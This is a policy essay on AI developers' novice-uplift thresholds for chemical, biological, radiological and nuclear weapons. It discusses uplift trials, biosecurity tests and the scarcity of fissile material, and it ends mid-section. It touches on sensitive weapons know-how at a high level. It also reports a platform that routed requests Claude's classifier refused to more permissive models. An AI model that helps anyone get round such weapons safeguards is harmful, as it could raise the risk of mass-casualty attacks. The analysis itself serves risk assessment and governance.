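# Why a novice-uplift threshold suits biological weapons better than chemical, radiological and nuclear ones

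## What is a novice-uplift tier, and why might the type of weapon matter?

Several of the companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing new models for dangerous abilities and adding protections to models that have them. These frameworks have covered help with making weapons since the first ones appeared in 2023. Language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude learn a great deal of chemistry, biology and physics in training, and the developers worry that a model could guide someone through work that used to require a specialist.

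The novice-uplift tier is the lowest weapons threshold in a framework. A model reaches it when it could meaningfully help novices make or obtain a known weapon. A novice is a person with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and no weapons expertise. "Uplift" is how much using the model improves a person's ability to complete a task, compared with a baseline of whatever they would have had without it. How much a model's help matters depends partly on who gets it. A state weapons programme already employs specialists, while a novice has none to call on, and there are far more novices than weapons programmes.

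The early frameworks applied this tier to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, usually abbreviated as CBRN. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its tier in 2025, and Anthropic narrowed its own to chemical and biological weapons in 2026. Whether one tier can sensibly cover all four types depends on what stops a novice in each case.

### The four weapon classes

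Chemical weapons harm people who breathe in, swallow or touch a toxic substance. The substance does not reproduce, and it thins out as it drifts, so the harm stays near the place of release and downwind of it. The number of casualties depends heavily on how much of the substance the attacker has and how much of it reaches people.

Biological weapons cause disease with living agents, such as bacteria and viruses, or with toxins that living things produce. Some of these agents spread from person to person, so an outbreak can travel far from the place of attack and keep growing after the attack ends. But anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, and toxins do not reproduce.

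A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material, or exposes people to it, without a nuclear explosion. Radiation injures tissue quickly at high doses and raises the risk of cancer at lower ones. Wind, vehicles and clothing can carry the material some distance, but it does not multiply. Much of the damage may come from evacuating and cleaning up the contaminated area.

Nuclear weapons release energy from a chain reaction in fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Blast, heat and radiation from a single device can destroy the centre of a city. Fallout, the radioactive debris of the explosion, can harm people far downwind, though it too decays and does not multiply.

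Of the weapons on the list, only a contagious biological agent can turn a small release into a large disaster by itself. With any of the others, the attacker has to supply all the material that causes the harm.

The developers also set a minimum level of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic (2023) had used nearly the same figures to define a catastrophe. A poisoning that killed a dozen people would fall well short of this threshold. Because economic damage counts, a weapon that killed few people could still qualify if it made an expensive place unusable. OpenAI rates biological threats as potentially more severe than chemical ones, and nuclear risks as likely to be much more severe than radiological ones.

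### How a threshold triggers safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says stronger safeguards are needed. Anthropic describes the principle as an "if-then" commitment: if a model exceeds the threshold, then the developer must apply stricter protections. The developer does not have to wait for an attack, or for evidence that anyone is planning one.

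Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, staff first check whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one they examined in full. It counts as such if there has been a fourfold rise in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, or if six months of improvements in methods for getting more out of a model have accumulated. Staff then carry out a comprehensive assessment. They map how an attacker could do serious harm, including the bottlenecks that the model's abilities might remove. They test the model on relevant tasks, using versions without the usual safety training because an attacker might steal the model or find a way around its refusals. They also estimate how much better the model could get before the next round of tests. A report then goes to the chief executive and a designated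 Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision.

Under that procedure, Anthropic has to show that a model is far enough below the threshold, and if it cannot, it acts as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic acknowledged that it might do this for a substantial period with models that nobody had shown to be close to the threshold. A developer can therefore switch on its safeguards without having shown that any novice could build a weapon with the model's help, and this is more likely in domains where the tests are less conclusive.

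The novice tier required two kinds of safeguards. The first protected against misuse by the model's users, with layers such as refusals, monitoring and quick fixes when someone found a way past them. The second protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft by criminals, terrorist groups and other non-state attackers. Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals and run the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic now commits to keep at least this level of protection at its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

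OpenAI follows a similar sequence. It starts with automated tests, for which it has chosen score levels beforehand that suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the scores along with other evidence, such as how sound the tests were. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. OpenAI calls the novice level "High" and will not release a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The next level is "Critical", which for weapons includes capabilities such as helping an expert create a new and highly dangerous threat. At that level, OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

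All this costs money and gets in the way of some legitimate users, so it matters where a threshold sits. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) adopts a principle of proportionality, under which the most stringent safeguards should go to the models that pose the greater risk. A tier would break that principle if it covered a weapon for which models make no real difference, or left out one for which they do.

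### Who the novice is, and compared with what

Anthropic set its 2024 threshold at the ability to significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. In 2025, OpenAI described meaningful help that enables "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)" to create known biological or chemical threats. The word "relevant" makes OpenAI's definition of a novice slightly narrower. A civil engineer who turns to microbiology is a novice under Anthropic's wording but may fall below the novice level under OpenAI's.

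OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. OpenAI's is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. Anthropic's baseline in 2023 was search engines and textbooks. It later specified that it would compare what attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. It assumed that the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

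The baseline is fixed in the past, even though a real attacker in 2026 can also use other AI models, because a moving baseline could let protections weaken across the industry. Each company could compare its model with a rival's, find that its own added little, and release it with weak protections, and the next company could do the same. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the comparison in 2023 for this reason, to avoid a "race to the bottom". However, the comparison becomes harder to run each year, because testers cannot give a volunteer the internet as it was at the baseline date. In a footnote to its 2025 policy, Anthropic conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice and said that the note serves to clarify the concept.

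Two details in the 2025 policy affect how the threshold applies to different types of weapon. Anthropic assumes the attackers have money and time, but its published definition doesn't specify which controlled materials they can get. The policy also has two versions of the threshold. In the summary table, the model must help people create or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it, while in the detailed appendix, help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying one is enough. The two versions are nearly equivalent for a weapon that a determined novice could complete. But if a weapon has one nearly impassable step, a model could meet the appendix's version by giving real help with the easy parts, without ever bringing anyone near a working device.

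The wording has otherwise remained in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, now for chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's wording may not last as long. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting its framework.

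### One heading for four weapons

In 2023 neither company's threshold distinguished between types of weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published that December, listed CBRN threats as a single category alongside cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI (2023) graded the category from low to critical. A model that helped existing experts make a known threat rated medium, and OpenAI could still release it. A model that enabled anyone with basic training in a relevant field to make a CBRN threat rated high, and OpenAI could not release it unless safeguards lowered the rating. This novice threshold applied to all four types of weapon, but OpenAI's only example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course.

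Anthropic's first policy, three months earlier, also grouped the four together. It listed help for individuals who want to create CBRN or cyber threats as one of two sources of catastrophic risk. Anthropic noted in a footnote that some of the four domains would become more or less relevant for evaluation over time, and announced that it would evaluate bioweapons risks first.

OpenAI said it chose these categories partly for operational efficiency and to keep the list short, and it called its own risk levels speculative, so the grouping should not be read as a theory. OpenAI had also noticed the main difficulty with it. In the rationale for the high level, it wrote that help for people with basic training calls for a drastic response, especially where the weapon is biological or chemical, because the materials needed for those are "not as onerous". That is a reason to treat the classes differently,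 but in 2023 OpenAI kept them under one heading. The single heading is still used in some places. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which documents how the company meets its legal obligations, names CBRN as one risk category.

### A simple model of success

To carry out an attack a person needs to know what to do, get the material, get the equipment, and deliver the result to its target. Failure at any one step means failure overall. The chance of success is therefore roughly a product:

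P(success) ≈ P(knowledge) × P(material) × P(equipment) × P(delivery)

Each factor is the chance of completing that step, given that the person has completed the earlier ones. Knowledge here includes facts that someone can look up and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down and people usually learn by doing. The bottleneck is the step that most limits success.

A language model mainly changes the first factor. Suppose that it raises a novice's chance of passing the knowledge step from K₀ to K₁ and leaves the rest alone. Then

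increase in P(success) ≈ (K₁ − K₀) × P(material) × P(equipment) × P(delivery)

The uplift can be small for two reasons. K₀ may already be high because the novice could have learned enough without the model, which leaves little for the model to add. Or one of the other factors may be close to zero, in which case even perfect knowledge would not be enough. The uplift cannot exceed the product of the last three factors, however good the advice is.

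The ratio K₁/K₀ behaves differently, which can mislead people who design tests. If a model doubles a novice's chance of passing the knowledge step, it doubles the chance of overall success for every weapon, whatever the other factors are, but a negligible chance is still negligible when doubled. A test that measures only how much better people do on questions or written plans could therefore give the same result for a weapon a novice can finish and one a novice cannot.

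The model is crude in three ways. First, its steps are not fully separate, since someone who understands a process well may find a substitute for a missing material or make do with poorer equipment. Second, AI systems can affect more than the knowledge step. OpenAI reports that its biological tests also examine whether a model can work with outside tools, such as those for placing orders online. Third, the product gives only the chance of success, not how many people would try or how much harm a success would do, so a weapon that novices could build might still fall short of the severe-harm bar.

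Even so, the product shows that a novice-uplift tier rests on the assumption that lack of knowledge is what holds most people back. Anthropic's stated reason for the tier was that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause catastrophic damage. That follows if the assumption is true. Where the main obstacle is something else, the tier could go wrong in either direction. If help with any one step counts, a model that is merely good at science could trigger the full safeguards while improving almost nobody's chances of success. If only help with the whole chain counts, perhaps no model would ever reach the threshold, however much information it could provide. That leaves open what the tier should measure for a weapon whose bottleneck is not knowledge.

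## Why was the novice trigger built mainly around biology?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the stricter protections that its policy attaches to the novice-uplift tier. It calls these protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The tier still covered all four types of weapon, but most of the evidence behind the decision concerned biology. The tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model included a trial of planning how to acquire a bioweapon, several sets of virology tasks and a quiz on bioweapons. Anthropic concluded from the results that it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help novices.

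### Severity

That September, Anthropic explained in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) why it had concentrated on biology. Its first reason was that a virus could spread far beyond the people an attacker first exposed, so a successful attack could be unusually severe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, cites a United Nations forecast that COVID-19 would cost the world economy nearly $8.5 trillion over two years. That is many times the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI counts as severe harm. Anthropic also argues that robust defences against biological weapons are hard to build and that an attack might come without warning.

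Anthropic describes the risk of such an attack as low-probability and high-impact, and says its own staff disagree about the size of it. Terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and have caused limited casualties when they did. The argument therefore depends on multiplying a small probability by a very large harm. Anthropic quotes an estimate that COVID-19 caused between 7 and 13 million excess deaths. If an attack could kill 10 million people, then raising its probability by one in ten thousand would cause a thousand more deaths on average.

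The weak point is the probability of an attack, which nobody can measure directly. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* offers a method for estimating risk from test scores, using historical cases, experts' judgements and the rates of comparable events. Anthropic cites the paper to support the view that AI could materially raise the likelihood of an attack, but accepts that much uncertainty remains.

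The severity argument is also strong only for contagious agents, and much weaker for anthrax or toxins. Anthropic recognises this and prioritises biological threats with pandemic potential. Severity alone doesn't single out biology either, since nuclear weapons are catastrophic too, so the case for a *novice* threshold also depends on how hard the weapon is to get.

### Falling material barriers

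Anthropic's second reason is that biology has become easier. Made-to-order DNA now costs less, suppliers sell standardised kits of reagents (the substances an experiment uses), and ordinary laboratory machines are easy to get. Anthropic describes the old difficulty of getting such things as a "passive" defence against biological weapons, and thinks it may have weakened. If it has, lack of know-how becomes a larger part of what stops a novice, and a language model can supply that know-how.

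Cheaper materials matter to a threshold for AI because, in the product model of an attack, they increase the effect of the same AI advice. Suppose an AI model raises a novice's chance of getting through the knowledge step from 10% to 20%. If the novice has a 5% chance of getting through everything else, the advice adds half a percentage point to the overall chance of success. If cheaper materials and equipment raise that 5% to 25%, the same advice adds two and a half points.

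Anthropic gives no measurements of how far the barriers have fallen, and its examples concern making a pathogen rather than delivering it. Governments can also restore some barriers. Anthropic welcomed a proposal in the United States' AI Action Plan to strengthen screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would make material harder to get even for someone with good advice.

The argument also depends on language models being more useful than the search engines novices already have. Anthropic argues that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and that a web page cannot help when an unfamiliar procedure goes wrong. A capable model could point the user to reliable sources, explain practical details that published papers leave out, and interpret results as they came in. By February 2026 Anthropic was justifying its narrower focus on chemical and biological weapons by arguing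 that radiological and nuclear weapons are held back more by access to materials than by lack of know-how.

### Biology was easier to test

Developers probably also chose biology because organisations in that field could help them measure how close their models were to the threshold. Without such measurements, a threshold is of little use. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about problems that come up in virology laboratories. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for science, had produced LAB-Bench, a set of tasks from biological research. The consulting firm Deloitte could provide staff experienced in biosecurity to question models and grade people's work.

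Anthropic does not list this among its reasons, so we can only guess how much it mattered. Some of the tests also came after Anthropic had decided to worry about biology. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science worked with Anthropic to develop its long virology tasks. But once the imbalance in testing existed, it tended to sustain itself, because a developer usually sees warning signs sooner in a field where it runs many tests than in one where it runs few. A later Anthropic system card that still uses the CBRN label has one heading for chemical risks, one for radiological and nuclear risks together, and several for biology.

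Tests existed, but they were not a good measure of danger. On the Virology Capabilities Test, human experts score 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic keeps under its lighter protections, scored 39.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Anthropic sensibly reports these figures only to show the trend. Sonnet 3.7 beat the experts without needing stricter protections, so beating them can't be the point at which novices become dangerous.

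### What the planning trial measured

Anthropic ran a trial to test how much models help real people. Participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use only the internet, while other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, all contractors from two outside firms, and Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

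The controls scored 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times the control score, and those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times. Anthropic had set the ASL-3 threshold for this test at 2.8 times the control score.

Opus 4 therefore received the stricter protections even though it scored below the threshold that was supposed to trigger them. The decision makes more sense given the uncertainty in the result. With a control score of 25%, the threshold is 70%, and Anthropic reports the Opus 4 score as 63% plus or minus 13 points, a range that includes 70%. Anthropic's procedure requires the company to show that a model is safely below the threshold, and a trial this small could not show that.

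A ratio threshold also depends heavily on how well the controls do. With controls at 25%, a perfect score would be four times the baseline. If the controls had scored 40%, a perfect score would have been only 2.5 times the baseline, and no model could have reached the threshold, however helpful.

Anthropic reported that participants who used Claude 4 models had substantially fewer critical failures in their plans than the controls did. But it acknowledged in its February report that every participant in the Opus 4 results still had critical failures. Deloitte staff who spent three days questioning the models similarly thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but made critical errors that would stop many actors from succeeding.

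A planning score shows how much a model improves a person's written answer. This matters because someone without a workable plan is unlikely to get much further. However, a rubric gives credit for each correct step, while a real project can fail completely at one step. A plan that scores 63% might have no chance of working, or it might need only one correction, and the score does not show which.

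Anthropic points out that a 2023 experiment with a similar design found no statistically significant difference between plans made with language models and plans made with the internet alone. It takes the contrast as a sign that models have improved. That seems likely, though two small, separate studies give only a rough measure of how much. Anthropic did not repeat its own trial for Opus 4.6. It now gives ASL-3 protections to any model roughly as capable as Opus 4 or more capable, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might qualify for lesser protections.

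### What novices managed in the laboratory

Anthropic had already tried a laboratory experiment in 2024. Eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and the rest with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, and noticed that everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without Claude. It acknowledged that both findings were weak evidence because the study had only eight participants and the tasks were easy. It then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

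The Forum also helped fund the largest laboratory trial published so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous content). The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions.

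The tasks were proxies for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core tasks, in order, were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a kind researchers use to carry genes. Participants also had to measure small volumes of liquid and measure RNA. They received only the goal of each task and had to find their own methods and choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Staff graded the work without knowing which group it came from.

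Only 4 of the 77 people who had access to models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). This difference doesn't show whether the models helped or hurt, because the result is statistically compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

Part of the trouble was that hardly any participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it could easily have missed an effect that policymakers would care about.

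The individual tasks gave some sign of a benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers broke the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, they found that the model group had done better on 21 of them.

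The researchers combined the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The uncertainty range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI access modestly reduced success, to 2.62. The estimate for finishing the whole core sequence was 1.32 times, with a similarly wide range. These estimates use more of the data than the comparison of nine successes does, but they are best guesses rather than confirmed effects because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results.

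The laboratory trial is closer to the real worry than the planning trial, because its participants had to make things that worked. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, so the trial did not test the claim that materials have become easier to get. They also simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to join the steps into one project. Participants used models from mid-2025 and had four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

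The low completion rates support one part of Anthropic's argument. More than nine in ten people in the internet group failed even though they were given the equipment and materials, so a lack of knowledge or skill, or of time to acquire it, was enough to stop them. Novices in biology therefore seem to need the kind of help a model might give, though the trial did not show that the models tested could give enough of it.

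### How much protection does tacit knowledge give?

Sceptics think AI models can help novices less than it seems. Much of laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, such as recognising from small visual cues that a reaction is ready or that cells are unhealthy. If novices fail because they lack practical skill, even excellent written advice from a model could help them very little, and high scores on written tests would make models look more dangerous than they are.

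Some of what Hong and colleagues observed fits this view. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to put into words. People with models grew less convinced over the eight weeks that the models were helping, while people without them grew more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

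Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that people overrate the barrier of tacit knowledge, and that safety assessments which rely on it may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. The Norwegian case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult practical work, but it is a single case, chosen because he succeeded, and it involved chemistry rather than living organisms.

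The trial gives the reply better support. More than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, the task that was expected to depend on tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, partly because they had poor information. They needed the models to analyse genetic sequences and recommend the right materials, and the models often got both wrong. Better models could correct such mistakes without teaching anyone manual skills. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology already make fewer of them.

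Anthropic also suggested, based on its 2024 pilot, that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people had thought. But if novices do well with the internet alone, a model gives them less uplift, even though the overall danger is greater. The case for the novice tier is strongest for work that most people cannot learn from the internet but could learn from a patient and accurate adviser. Nobody has shown how much of weapons-related biology fits this description, and Anthropic lists experts' disagreement over tacit knowledge as one reason it remains uncertain how much real danger its models pose.

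### From novices to working scientists

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes the company's weapons tests as chemical and biological rather than CBRN. By September, the date of the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's main focus had shifted from novices to whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic already treats several models as able to give novices significant help with known weapons.

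Its trial participants have changed accordingly. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of an earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes trials with biologists who had PhD-level training but no weapons expertise. The graders found no plan that was both highly improved by the model and credible to carry out. Treating a model as past the novice threshold is a precaution, and these later trials cannot confirm that the model has crossed it, because the participants were not novices.

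The most direct evidence of who seeks this kind of help comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. None of these people was a novice. Anthropic calls them "working scientists" and does not assert that they intended harm.

In one case, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research at a military institute that would have enhanced a mosquito-borne virus. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer later set it up to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, a researcher spent weeks discussing with Claude experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals.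 The classifiers restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical.

A third person used Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not stop it, partly because the research was explicitly about weakening a virus. The last two cases involved the computer-aided design of venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes, and the classifiers interfered little. Anthropic says it intended this, since it built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds.

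Five cases cannot show that novices are not trying. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and says that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often unsophisticated and easier to block. A novice who asked outright for a weapon and was refused would probably not have been included. The sample also leans towards state research. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

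The cases show a limit to safeguards designed around a novice. A filter can look for the steps in making a known weapon, which few beginners have a good reason to ask about. Among specialists, the same question may come from someone developing a vaccine or someone making a virus more dangerous, and its wording often does not show which. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users, where it can check who is asking.

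## Does the scarcity of fissile material put nuclear weapons out of a novice's reach?

Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial failed even though they had every material they needed. A novice who set out to make a nuclear weapon would run into trouble earlier, when trying to get the material. Friess, Kütt and colleagues, in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*, describe fissile material as essential for all types of nuclear explosive, and advice cannot replace it. Whether nuclear weapons belong in a novice-uplift tier depends largely on how hard it is to get highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

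### Why only states have made it

Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because very little of it is the isotope (the variety of atom) that a weapon needs. The isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a state that wants enriched uranium has to build a large plant that separates them physically, very slightly at each of many steps. Plutonium is practically absent from nature, so states make it in reactors and then extract it from dangerously radioactive used fuel.

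In a declassified estimate from the 1960s, staff at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory calculated that a small country would pay about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, and $10 million a year to run them with several hundred employees (National Security Archive, 2025). They expected plutonium production to be the major expense of the weapon. US prices have risen roughly tenfold since then.

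Plants of this kind are also hard to hide. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that producing fissile material gives off detectable emissions or needs large, visible infrastructure, while final assembly can take place in a small laboratory. This is why monitoring has long focused on the material. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have produced fissile material.

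A private group would therefore have to steal fissile material or buy it from someone who had stolen it. Analysts usually treat a gift from a government as unlikely, because the government would lose control of the weapon and risk retaliation if anyone traced the material back to it.

### How governments guard it

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors visit declared sites, review operating records, and install seals and cameras. Safeguards are meant to detect a government diverting material from its civilian programme, and they don't physically stop a thief. Inspectors also largely missed Iraq's extensive secret nuclear programme, which came to light in 1991. The IAEA then gained broader inspection powers in states that agreed to them.

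Export controls cover the equipment for making fissile material. The main supplier states license sales of nuclear technology and coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which they set up after India's 1974 nuclear test. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a smuggling network that evaded the controls for years, but his customers were governments, which had the money and staff to build an enrichment plant from the parts.

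Physical protection is the part aimed directly at thieves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), operators rely on several independent layers of security, so an intruder who gets past one still faces the others. They apply the strictest measures to the most dangerous material. Cameras and alarms detect intruders, and barriers slow them down to give armed guards time to respond. Operators also keep facility layouts and transport schedules secret, so lack of information is part of what keeps thieves from obtaining the material.

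### Is there really so little of it?

The world has a lot of fissile material, but very few people can get at it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates how much each country holds. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) puts the world total at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025. The strictest international protection rules apply to amounts as small as a few kilograms.

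| Tonnes, start of 2025 | Highly enriched uranium | Separated plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 1,240 | 570 |
| In weapons or available for them | 1,100 | 140 |
| Not available for weapons | 140 | 430 |
| Under international safeguards or other monitoring | about 8 | 165 |

International inspectors therefore monitor less than 1% of the uranium and under a third of the plutonium. The plutonium figure may be too high, since it includes 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium that the United States has the right to monitor but probably no longer inspects. Most of the material outside international monitoring belongs to states with nuclear weapons. It may be very well guarded, but outsiders can't verify that.

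Most of the plutonium available for weapons is in Russia (about 88 tonnes) and the United States (38 tonnes). The largest civilian stocks are in Britain and France. These estimates are getting harder to make. China stopped declaring its civilian plutonium after 2016, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that nuclear-armed states are generally becoming less open about their arsenals.

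Efforts to get rid of surplus material have also stalled. In May 2025 the United States ended a programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and made the material available to industry. Russia formally left a joint disposal agreement that October. If companies begin turning more weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, they will have to transport it and more people will handle it, so it will need guarding at each step.

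### What the trafficking records contain

From 1993 to 2025, member states reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA's database of nuclear and other radioactive material outside official control, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency links 359 of them to likely trafficking or malicious use. It considers 68% of the total unconnected with either, and could not determine the intent behind 24%.

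Only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material, a category that includes ordinary uranium as well as the kinds a weapon needs. Most seizures of potentially weapons-usable material involved grams, and a few involved kilograms, most recently in 1994. The typical trafficker was an opportunist with little planning or technical skill, though the IAEA has noticed a few better-organised cases in the past decade. Some sellers had no radioactive material and were trying to cheat the buyer.

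The record is reassuring but incomplete. Seizures reveal only sales that failed, and the IAEA says it does not know how many succeeded. Thefts that no one has noticed are also missing from the record. A few seized grams might be everything the seller had, or a sample from a larger amount.

States report incidents to the IAEA voluntarily, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported any in 2025, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). They reported 236 incidents, up from 147 the year before, but the IAEA attributes the rise to states reporting older incidents late. The annual figures are a poor guide to whether smuggling is getting worse.

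The database also records 730 thefts and attempted thefts, over half of them during transport. Most of the lost or stolen items were radioactive sources from industry and medicine, which cannot produce a nuclear explosion.

### The Nth Country Experiment

If material is the main obstacle, people who have none should still be able to work out how a weapon would function. The Livermore laboratory tested this in the 1960s with the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown next country to get the bomb. American officials expected more countries to seek nuclear weapons, and the laboratory wanted to know what a country could achieve without access to secrets.

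The laboratory began in the spring of 1964 with two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They had to design a weapon with a militarily significant effect that a small nation could use to gain influence abroad. They could read only unclassified literature and request unclassified technical support, including time on the laboratory's computers. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that its members' visible reactions couldn't give them hints.

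The laboratory had planned on one year, but the physicists worked part-time and took almost three, putting in about three person-years of work. They chose a harder type of weapon than they needed to, partly because it interested them more. Nobody built the device, but after Dobson and Selden had briefed officials, an experienced weapons designer told them that it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The project's report concluded that a government with limited resources could design a credible weapon from open sources.

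This is good evidence that secrecy about design did not hold back a capable team, even in 1967, but it is much weaker evidence about novices. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden knew nothing secret about weapons, but they ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. He also thought that understanding was much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints. The team only produced a design on paper. They assumed that their imaginary country had factories, skilled workers and plutonium, so they never had to find out how much practical skill building the weapon would take.

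A modern language model might bring an undergraduate somewhat closer to those three physicists' level of knowledge. That would greatly increase the knowledge term of the product model, but the person would still end up roughly where the Livermore team did, with a plausible design and no fissile material to build it.

### Two groups that tried

Two non-state groups are known to have made a serious effort to get nuclear weapons. One was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway, which was rich and had recruited trained scientists. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, apparently hoping to mine uranium there. US Senate investigators later reported that a senior member's notes included a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. There is no sign that the cult obtained one. Mined uranium would not have helped it much, because it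 would still have needed an enrichment plant. The cult put far more work into chemical and biological weapons, and its chemical weapons killed people.

Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s, according to a former member who testified in a New York court in 2001. Many analysts suspect the sellers were swindlers, which would fit the frauds in the IAEA's records. In August 2001 Osama bin Laden met two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, wrote in his memoir that one of them told bin Laden that fissile material would be the hardest thing to get. The American invasion of Afghanistan that autumn broke up whatever work was under way.

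Al-Qaeda and Aum were both far better placed than a lone novice, and both failed to get the material. They never reached the later steps, so their failures do not show whether they could have built a weapon if someone had sold them the material. Two cases are also a small sample. Al-Qaeda lost its base before it had run out of options, and Aum turned to weapons that were easier to make.

### Would stolen material be enough?

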